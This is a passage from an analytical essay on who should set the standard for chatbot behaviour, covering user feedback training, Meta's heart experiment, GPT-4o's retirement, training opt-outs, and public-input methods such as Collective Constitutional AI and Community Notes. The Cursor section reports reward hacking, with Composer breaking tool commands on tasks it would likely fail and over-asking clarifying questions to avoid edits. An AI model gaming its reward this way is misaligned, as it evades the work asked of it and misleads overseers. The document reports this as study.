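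The evidence is less clear for the most serious harms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of them died. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had tested an earlier model in 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Krueger told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

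In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may do harm, or unhappy people may use chatbots more, and OpenAI says it is still unclear how far AI causes mental health crises. But a company can have reason to look for harm before it is proven, and in spring 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

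This argument depends heavily on how broadly the category of foreseeable harm is defined. Anyone can foresee that a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people will harm somebody. If that were enough, every developer would be to blame for any harm its chatbot did, and foreseeability would no longer separate careful companies from careless ones. Hilbert guards against this by also asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For HH, the alternatives would have taken little effort: a lower weight on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a test for sycophancy, or another month of work on the version that made the experts uneasy. Other faults may have no known remedy, in which case the developer can only choose whether to release the model.

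Hilbert sometimes claims more than foreseeability can support. The article quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who called it nonsense to deny intending the means one takes to a chosen end. Flattery was the means by which HH became popular. But people who take a means to an end, in Anscombe's sense, know what they are doing, and the managers who approved HH apparently did not realize why users liked it. On Hilbert's scale that is negligence, or recklessness if the staff warnings had reached them, but not purpose. By December 2025 OpenAI could no longer use that excuse, because it had publicly explained how user signals can favor agreeable answers. If a later model had become sycophantic for the same reason, the company would have acted with knowledge of the risk.

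The developer is also less unified than this view suggests. In 2023, when Turley's team began measuring how often people used ChatGPT, colleagues asked why it should matter whether people used it at all. In April 2025, the employees who knew the Spec best had doubts about HH, but other employees had the power to approve or stop the launch, and they relied on the A/B test.

A company that always released whichever candidate won its A/B test would still have chosen that policy and could drop it at any time, much as a captain who leaves the ship on autopilot remains the captain. That is a good reason to hold the company responsible for the result, but a poor reason to say that the model does what the company wants, because the company would have stopped forming its own view of how the model should behave. OpenAI's promise to block a launch on its testers' judgment, even when the metrics are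 good, amounts to a promise to form such a view.

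## The view that the users who react are the overseer

Leaving the standard to the developer means a few employees decide how a chatbot speaks to hundreds of millions of people. Coyne warns that this risks elitism and paternalism. Han and colleagues object on more practical grounds that training on annotators' ratings pursues "proxy preferences defined by researchers", when the aim should be to serve the people who use the model. On this view, users set the standard through their reactions, and the company's engineers only collect those reactions and train the model on them.

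### Why users might judge better

Users know why they want an answer. Someone who asks for a cake without nuts may be baking for a child with an allergy or may dislike almonds, and an annotator who reads the same request has to guess. Users also reveal a good deal about their purposes during a conversation. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27 percent of the messages opened a conversation, 40 percent made a new request, and 26.5 percent repeated the earlier request with added guidance, such as asking for more detail. After the fifth turn, 83 percent of messages were repeated requests with guidance.

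Such corrections can help even if the user doesn't know the right answer. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed to the faulty step in a math solution without fixing it. Training on the resulting revisions raised a small model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent.

Users also find out whether the answer worked. Dong and colleagues argue that no automatic test can tell whether code does what a real project needs, so the programmer responsible for the project is the best check available. That programmer has to maintain the code, unlike an annotator who only picks the better of two snippets. The improvement in Dong and colleagues' model carried over to programmers whose edits it had not learned from, and kept growing with more data.

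The number of users also supports this view, because no company could brief and pay annotators to cover every purpose for which people use a chatbot. Jin and colleagues trained one model on conversations with 1,268 people, each of whom contributed only a few, and another on about the same amount of data from ten heavy users. The model trained on the larger group did better.

Finally, users can refuse what a company would impose on them. Annotators who follow the company's guidelines will reward a preachy chatbot if the guidelines favor preaching, but users can mark it down or leave. A company could anticipate this with Han and colleagues' heart predictor. They used it to score ten versions of Meta's chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when each version went live (1 would be a perfect match). They propose using the predictor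 to help block releases that would earn fewer hearts, which would give users something like a veto for as long as the company chose to honor it.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor has gone further than most companies in letting users' behavior drive training. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues explained that the company trains Composer, its coding model, mainly in simulated programming projects. Because the person using a computer is harder to simulate than the computer itself, the team added training on real sessions with programmers. Cursor had already used this method on Tab, which completes code as people type.

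Cursor's software records how programmers respond to Composer's work and turns those responses into rewards. In each cycle, the team gathers billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, from people using the current version. It then adjusts the model and runs tests on the new version, including the company's own CursorBench. If nothing has become significantly worse, the new version goes live and the next cycle begins. Each cycle takes about five hours, so the reactions are to the version being trained or one almost identical to it. Training on older reactions would be more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.

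In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the programmer's code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. Waiting time fell by 10.3 percent, which could itself have made people less irritable. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of participants or a margin of error. They also don't say how far these measures overlap with the rewards used in training. If they are largely the same, the test shows that training improved the measures it targeted, but not how much better the code became.

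The team also reported two cases of reward hacking. Composer often calls tools, for instance to read a file, by issuing commands in a fixed format. The engineers originally discarded any example with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

Some invented numbers show why breaking the command raised the expected reward. Suppose that success scores 1 point, failure scores −1, and Composer has a 30 percent chance of completing a hard task. An honest attempt scores $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.4$ points on average, while a broken command scores 0 because the example is discarded, so breaking the command is the better policy. The engineers fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures. With these numbers, a broken command would then score −1, which is worse than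 the average for an honest attempt.

The second hack was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The company wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous. But the reward never penalized asking too much, so Composer edited less and less. The engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and rewrote the reward.

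Meta's researchers had run into the opposite problem in their work on AI characters, where rewarding thumbs-ups taught a model to stop asking clarifying questions. Programmers and people chatting for fun may well want different numbers of questions, but neither group had asked for the change it got. Each change resulted from the company's rule for turning behavior into a score.

Jackson and colleagues nevertheless think that real users protect against cheating. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people with work to do are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They have a point, because a programmer whose assistant keeps failing will complain or switch to another product. But the broken commands went unpunished because the engineers were throwing away the sessions in which users had reason to complain. Each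 programmer saw only one or two of the clarifying questions, which may have looked sensible. Somebody had to look across all users to see the trend, and the team's published chart tracks Composer's edits, not its users' complaints. A bug report also helps only if an engineer reads it and agrees that the behavior is a bug.

The post describes the programmer as "the person who oversees and directs its actions". That is true of the task at hand, because the programmer makes the request, reads the code and can undo it, but the engineers oversee the training.

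### What the hearts rewarded

Meta's heart experiment tested the effect of giving users' reactions more weight. As the weight on hearts rose, the chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Both versions trained on hearts ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent in the baseline to 2.0 percent in the moderate version and 2.8 percent in the aggressive one. On prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, the failure rate rose from 11.4 percent in the baseline to 12.8 and 12.7 percent in those versions.

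Someone who thinks the users are the overseer could accept most of this. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company, and people who use a chatbot for company may reasonably want more warmth than an annotator would reward. The aggressive version's gain in hearts is also very unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate version's gain of 9.7 percent is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 1 percent to about 19 percent.

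However, hearts could not be the only standard. Han and colleagues found their heart predictor poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. To control the goodbyes, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores high for helpfulness. The helpfulness score comes from annotators, so users' reactions would count only when an answer met the annotators' standard.

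Users disagree even about tone. Jin and colleagues had a language model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. It classed 84.5 percent as preferring serious, formal answers and 4.9 percent as preferring casual, friendly and humorous ones. Heart reactions had pushed Meta's chatbot toward the second style. The two products attract different people for different purposes, and a heart suits a warm message better than a formal one. A company that let users decide the tone would still have to choose which users to ask.

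### A separate version for each user

One way to avoid such disagreements is to let each user oversee a personal version of the model. In the WildChat sample, about 60 percent of users wanted expert-level answers and 24 percent wanted answers that a beginner could follow. A single compromise would disappoint many users in both groups. A personal version also makes it clear whose intention the model should serve.

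Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested a method that moves in this direction, called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). A language model reads a user's past conversations and writes a short "persona" describing the user, for example as someone who likes statistics and concrete evidence. The researchers then use the persona in two ways.

If the user has followed up an answer with guidance, the model rewrites the answer accordingly, and training treats the rewrite as better than the original. If there is no follow-up, the model writes 64 answers to the request. A reward model that has the persona in front of it scores them, and training treats the highest-scoring answer as better than the lowest-scoring one. Either way, the result is a pair of answers, and training makes the following quantity as large as possible on average:

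$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x, p)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x, p)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $p$ is the persona, $y^+$ is the better answer and $y^-$ is the worse one. The trained model gives an answer the probability $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy of the starting model gives it the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. $\beta$ controls how sharply the formula responds to a change, and $\sigma$ again maps its input to a number between 0 and 1. Before training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. If $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the bracket rises to 1.39 and $\sigma$ gives 0.8.

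Each user has their own persona $p$, but all users share $\theta$, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The "personal version" is therefore the shared model with a note about the user placed before the request. When one user's complaint changes $\theta$, it changes the model for everyone. To fully oversee a personal version, a user would need a separate copy of the model, or at least a separate set of adjustments.

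The method made answers more personal. Jin and colleagues tested it on 100 users, and OpenAI's o3 model judged whether the new answers suited each user better than ChatGPT's originals. The small Llama model they started from won 32.5 percent of the overall comparisons. After it was trained on rewrites and given the persona, it won 54.9 percent. Ten people recruited for the study also preferred the trained models' answers to the starting model's about 73 percent of the time.

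It is less clear that users did the overseeing. They never saw the 64 candidate answers. One model wrote their personas, another chose between answers on their behalf, and a third judged the result, while the ten human judges stood in for other people. The researchers also used reward models to filter out poor data. Training on rewrites raised the overall win rate by more than 20 points with the filter, but by only 2.5 points without it. The filter was meant to deal with harmful feedback and muddled requests, but Jin and colleagues also count as noise "signals misaligned with common expectations". It may therefore remove feedback from users with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from a personal version of the model.

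Cursor is exploring a version of the idea for organizations whose code differs from most other code. This may be easier to justify than a persona, because a company can decide what it wants from a coding assistant and appoint someone to speak for it. It could also complain if the tailored model didn't do what it wanted.

Even perfect tailoring to each user would settle only matters that affect that user alone. A user may choose blunt answers or no jokes. But if the user wants help deceiving someone else, that person also has an interest in the model's response and has no way to rate it.

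### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

The people who protested against GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 had thought about what they wanted, which users don't have to do before tapping a heart. OpenAI had publicly explained its problem with flattery. It had also added guardrails to newer models to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationships that people had formed with GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The protesters wanted the old model anyway. One wrote on X that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". During a live podcast with Sam Altman, a host said that thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat.

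These users had made the same demand in August 2025, when OpenAI first tried to withdraw the model. Since then, OpenAI had responded to their complaints by letting people choose a "friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. A preference that lasts six months, despite public criticism and the offer of a substitute, is much better evidence of what someone wants than a heart reaction.

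This doesn't show whether the preference was good for them. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Fortune that a friendly chatbot might help isolated or neurodivergent people practice social skills, but that some users could grieve for the model as they would for a friend. OpenAI based its guardrails on a judgment about users in general, which could be wrong about a particular person. The protesters were a tiny share of ChatGPT's users and could speak only for themselves. The model's training may also have partly caused their attachment.

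Coyne's theory gives them little support. Coyne considers a chatbot's tone largely the developer's decision, because the company owns the product and has its reputation at stake. Coyne accepts that the company may want evidence of what customers like, but sees no moral need to consult them about style. That seems right for details like exclamation marks, but it is harder to accept when people rely on a particular manner for comfort, since the style is then much of what the product does for them.

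User protests led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o in August but did not prevent its retirement in February. When Altman restored the model, he said that OpenAI would consider how many people used it in deciding when to retire it, which left the company free to decide how many were too few. In response to the retirement, some users tried to build their own copies by training models on GPT-4o's answers, which were still available through OpenAI's service for programmers. These users were the overseers of their copies, because they chose what to imitate, judged the results and could stop whenever they liked. However, they had to leave ChatGPT to do this, and they still needed OpenAI to keep the service running while they worked.

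### Whether users have authority over the model

To have authority in Coyne's sense, users would have to be representative of the public, and the developer would have to agree to be bound by their judgments. Even if every user reacted, companies' data settings would make the first condition hard to meet. Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but leaves out business customers' data unless they opt in. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company could train on prompts, suggestions and code snippets from individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, from April 24, 2026 unless they opted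 out, while accounts that belong to organizations were exempt.

According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company doesn't train on data from anyone who has Privacy Mode switched on, but it may train its models on other users' prompts, code and editing actions. *Cursor*, a guide by the consultancy Equal Experts, describes Privacy Mode as automatic for business accounts, while individuals on the free and Pro plans had to switch it on themselves. The tailored versions of Composer that Cursor is considering would presumably require organizations to share data that Privacy Mode withholds.

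These exemptions protect trade secrets, but they also weaken the best argument for trusting users. Dong and colleagues valued programmers' edits because the programmers were accountable for the finished code. Many people with that kind of accountability work for companies, and their reactions are the most likely to be missing. A model sold to banks and hospitals may therefore learn how to behave mainly from individuals with personal accounts.

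The second condition more clearly fails. Cursor's engineers rewrote the reward when they disliked its effects, Meta's researchers limited the weight on hearts, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o over its users' objections. It would also be unwise to bind developers to reactions as they now score them. If Cursor had promised to abide by its original reward, it would have had to keep the broken commands. A company could sensibly promise to follow a decision that people made deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, but users who edit a model's output or return to it are seldom deciding how it should behave.

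Many users don't know that they are taking part. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that people may be unaware both that companies train on their chats and that they can opt out. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), researchers asked people who had used chatbots for emotional support about privacy controls. Of those shown an opt-out from training, 14 percent had used one in such conversations, compared with 46 percent for deleting a conversation. Some didn't understand what opting out would do.

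The defaults have also shifted, and leaving a default setting unchanged is weak evidence that a user chose it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined six leading developers and found that all of them trained on users' chats. Until September 2025, Anthropic did so only with a user's explicit agreement, but it then switched to training on chats unless users opt out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* now says that the company uses chats to improve its models if "you choose to allow us". AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, which compiles companies' statements, listed Claude on December 2, 2026 as one of 15 AI tools, out of 27, that train on users' data by default.

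The wording of the controls can add to the confusion. In *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), one ChatGPT user complained that a setting once labeled "chat history and model training" was now described only as improving the model for everyone. Another reported that a policy update had switched training back on after they opted out.

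Pressing a feedback button can also undo part of an opt-out. If a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years after such feedback and may train on it. Google collects more, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the answers published with it, updated in October 2026. If a user has turned off "Keep activity" and then sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of chats as context, along with any files in them. A developer needs context to understand a thumbs-down on an almond cake recipe, but the user who meant to complain about the recipe may also have handed over a conversation from the same morning about a child's illness.

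Opt-outs mainly cover how companies may use the content of conversations. Companies can also record whether a person came back the next day and use that to choose which version of a model to release. Google keeps information about how often people use Gemini until they delete their accounts. OpenAI's explanation of its training controls doesn't mention a way for users to keep their return visits out of its A/B tests. Someone could therefore opt out of training, never press a feedback button, and still help select the next model by using the current one.

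Companies could tell people more at the moment they react. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study with users and staff of the online marketplace eBay, found that feedback forms often failed to explain what users would gain. A line such as "your feedback will help improve the model" mostly describes a benefit to the company. Participants liked a version that thanked them and included a link to withdraw their feedback, and several said it made them think someone would take their comments seriously. Jin and colleagues expect people to offer more written feedback once they know a model will learn from it. Such users would at least be judging on purpose, though they would still have no say in how much their judgment counted.

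## The view that a representative public should set the standard

Users' reactions to a chatbot show what some of them liked, but nobody chose those users to speak for others or asked them to decide anything. Some researchers and companies have therefore tried to recruit people who resemble the public, tell them that their answers may shape a model, and ask how it should behave. Such a group could have the authority that users' reactions lack. Coyne compares raters with that authority to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions are more than advice.

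Users' reactions would still be useful. If the public decided that a chatbot should be honest even when honesty is unwelcome, a developer could use thumbs-ups to choose among honest answers. If users preferred a dishonest answer, the developer would follow the public's decision.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on the principles in its constitution. A language model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the company trains Claude on those choices. This method lets the public influence the training by writing principles, without having to rate thousands of answers.

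*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this approach with 1,002 American adults. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools did not cover. The researchers screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

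Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, a third of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution, and participants could add their own after voting on 30. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that no constitution could meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

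Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and in this case it found two. The researchers scored each statement $s$ by its "group-aware consensus":

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

$P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated probability that a randomly chosen member of group $g$ agrees with statement $s$, and $\Pi$ means that the probabilities for all groups are multiplied together. Suppose there are two groups, one twice as large as the other. A statement that 86 percent of each group supports scores $0.86 \times 0.86 = 0.74$. A statement supported by 99 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller one also has 86 percent support overall, but it scores only $0.99 \times 0.60 = 0.59$.

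The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723, so the first statement in the example would have been included and the second would not. They merged similar statements and turned the results into instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

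They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior than bad.

The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and math. On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. They rated the model trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists believe it was real,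 while the other model declined to answer.

These differences fit the two texts, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The public also did not rank its principles, so the model chose which to follow when two conflicted.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal article, objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly answers this, because a majority that forms one group can't get a statement through alone. But the formula protects only the groups that Polis finds. If a religious minority makes up 5 percent of each group and unanimously opposes a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores $0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.90$ and goes into the constitution.

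### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI asked people to judge answers rather than principles. In February 2025 it reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behavior and proposed rules. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) described a larger exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

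OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, so the agreement may come partly from that training rather than from the Spec matching people's preferences.

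The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals for the Spec. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. Reading every response by hand would become impractical with many more participants.

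OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others, and setting aside the rest "based on principle or feasibility". LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists political content generation among the areas where OpenAI updated its guidelines. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also said it was less likely to accept changes to the higher-ranking rules in the Spec, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

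In 2026 OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said that the company was still investing in collective alignment, "to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". This commits the company to asking the public for its views, but not to following them.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

The two surveys recruited people and gave them a task, whereas X's Community Notes relies on volunteers and tries to correct for their one-sidedness afterwards. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a principle known as bridging.

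Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the program's original name, set out the formula that predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Ratings run from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful". $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how much more generous this rater is than others. $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides. $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint and generosity. The system estimates the positions from the ratings, without labels for left or right, by placing people who rate the same notes alike close together.

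The system chooses all these numbers to make the following sum as small as possible, where $r_{un}$ is the rating that a person actually gave:

$$\sum (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2 + i_n^2 + \mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2)$$

The first part measures the errors in the predictions. The rest penalizes large numbers, five times more heavily for helpfulness and generosity than for viewpoint. When viewpoint and helpfulness could both explain a note's popularity, the system therefore attributes the popularity mostly to viewpoint.

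In an invented example, $\mu$ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and raters on the left are at −1 and those on the right at +1. Nine people on the left rate a note helpful and one person on the right rates it not helpful. The formula fits these ratings exactly if $i_n$ is 0.2 and $f_n$ is −0.5, because it then predicts $0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1$ for the left and $0.3 + 0.2 - 0.5 = 0$ for the right. A second note has five raters on each side, and four of the five on each side find it helpful. These ratings don't differ by viewpoint, so $f_n$ is 0, $i_n$ is 0.5, and the formula predicts 0.8 for everyone. The penalties change these figures only slightly.

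A note needs an $i_n$ of at least 0.40 to appear. The second note qualifies with 80 percent support, while the first fails with 90 percent. If ten people on the left had liked the first note and nobody on the right had rated it, it would have scored about 0.12, because with the penalties, viewpoint would have accounted for most of its popularity. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) described a version in November 2026 that still used the 0.40 threshold. Notes must also meet other conditions, including a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5.

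Wojcik and colleagues compared this method with an earlier rule that required 84 percent of ratings to be "helpful". In a survey of Twitter users, Democrats found the notes chosen by the new method about 3 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. In a separate A/B test, people who saw notes on posts were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or share those posts.

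The 2022 version of the method made a provisional decision on each note and then dropped raters who had agreed with fewer than 66 percent of those decisions. Together with a check on the quality of the notes that raters wrote themselves, this removed about half of the raters. The filter keeps out careless and malicious people, but it also excludes honest people who often disagree with the outcome, which makes the remaining raters less representative.

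Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that a single scale of viewpoints is too simple. The main division is between left and right, but they found another that they interpret as trust in institutions. Two conservatives may disagree about whether to believe a public health agency. If both find a note helpful, they have agreed across a real division, but the formula doesn't count this because it places them on the same side. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5 percent of those that were also neutral on the other scale, and 11.7 percent of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, so the gap doesn't measure how many X should have published.

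A small minority of raters also casts most of the ratings, and many notes never get enough ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every other condition in the core formula. About a third would have passed if more people had rated them in the same proportions. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) ran the published code on simulated ratings and raised the concern that small coordinated groups could influence which notes appear.

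### Applying cross-group agreement to AI models

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose training language models to write notes that score well on the formula. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a draft, use those predictions to estimate $i_n$, and pass the estimate to the language model as its reward. A draft that pleased only one side would earn little reward, whereas in Meta's experiment a heart counted the same regardless of how often the person who gave it agreed with others.

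Li and colleagues expect such a reward to have its own faults. The model might adopt a bland, inoffensive style, or learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. They suggest also rewarding new approaches and giving raters tools for checking a note's claims. They would let only humans rate the notes that models write, so people would still decide which ones appeared. Chatbot users have less control, because they give a thumbs-down after reading an answer and can only influence later ones.

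X began to move in this direction in February 2026, when it started a trial in which AI writes the first draft of a note and contributors help improve it. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), Keith Coleman of Community Notes called it a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback". At first, only contributors with "top writer" status could start such a note. AI programs could already submit notes through a separate route. R Street Institute's *New R Street Study* covers 423,915 notes written by people and 24 AI accounts from September 2025 through March 2026, and concludes that the AI writers outperformed the humans. This shows that models can write notes that pass the test, but not that they learned to do so from training on the ratings.

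Ordinary chatbot feedback is harder to handle this way. Many people rate the same note, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, so nobody with a different view can agree or disagree with that person's rating. A developer would have to predict how other people would react, or show the same answers to a varied group.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the second approach. They collected questions from Reddit on 20 divisive American issues, such as abortion and gun control, and had five AI models answer them. They also had GPT-5.4 argue for each side and write a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side's perspective. Then 7,434 Americans stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

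Stray and colleagues define the most neutral answer as the one with "maximum equal approval". To find it, they discard any answer if another does better with one side and no worse with the other, then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the sides. For example, if three answers have approval scores of 80 and 50, 68 and 66, and 60 and 60, the third is discarded because the second scores higher with both sides. The second then wins because its gap is 2 points and the first answer's is 30. The rule therefore rejects an answer that both sides dislike equally if another answer has more approval from both.

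The balanced answers won most often. On average, the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5 percentage points, and each side's approval was less than 10 points below its approval of answers that took its own side. The usual answers of every model except Grok pleased liberals more than conservatives. Each of the 1,600 answers had only about 19 raters, so the findings are more reliable for kinds of answers than for any single answer. The researchers used the ratings to evaluate models, not to train them, but a developer could use the same measure as a training reward or a release test.

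### Better feedback forms

A more modest proposal is to improve how companies collect feedback from the users they already have. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, the study by academic researchers and eBay, began with a review of 40 popular products with AI features. Eight had no way for users to give feedback on those features. The others almost always asked about bad answers, but they asked about good ones less often or in less detail. Their lists of possible complaints covered accuracy and tone, but only sometimes bias, harm or offensive content. Most didn't explain who would see the feedback or whether it would train a model.

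The researchers also had 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, assess a selection of the forms. They then built a prototype with a thumbs-up and thumbs-down, eight optional complaints to choose from and a box for comments, and tested it in interviews with 13 eBay buyers and sellers.

The interviews showed that a developer can easily misread a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Participants disagreed about whether they were rating the latest answer or the whole feature. Some who were given a serious problem to report thought the thumbs were only for voting, so they ignored them and looked for another way to complain. If ordinary users do the same, a company that trains on thumbs will learn more about dull answers than about dangerous ones. Participants also took "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous and doubted that they could judge whether something broke the law, so the researchers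 merged categories and recommended the label "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue".

Users liked the ready-made complaints because they were quick and seemed likely to reach the right team. Product teams benefit because a thumbs-down comes with a reason and can be sorted by type. eBay plans to base a new feedback template on the prototype. The study did not test whether such feedback makes a model better, and eBay had a stake in the work. It funded the academics, employed two of the four authors and reviewed the manuscript, though the outside researchers ran the user tests.

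The paper classes giving feedback through the form as "work" or "consultation", which rank below collaboration and ownership in the categories it borrows from research on public participation. It doesn't present the form as a way to share power. It recommends also involving users in design, and suggests collecting information about who gives feedback so that a company can correct for groups that rarely do.

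### Whether a thousand people can speak for the public

A thousand people chosen at random can give a fairly good measure of opinion in one country, even when the rules will apply to hundreds of millions. A sample of that size estimates the share of people who hold a view to within about 3 percentage points, 19 times out of 20, however large the country is. A million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from people who chose to click can be much further off, because adding more of the same kinds of people does not make the group more typical.

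A small sample has trouble representing many different groups. If a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each. Even with random selection, a sample of 37 has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. OpenAI also required participants to read English, and Anthropic's study excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, although a chatbot may affect them too. Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that their participants expressed the will of the American public. Larger samples and separate studies in other languages would help, and Stray and colleagues have shown that recruiting thousands of participants is practical.

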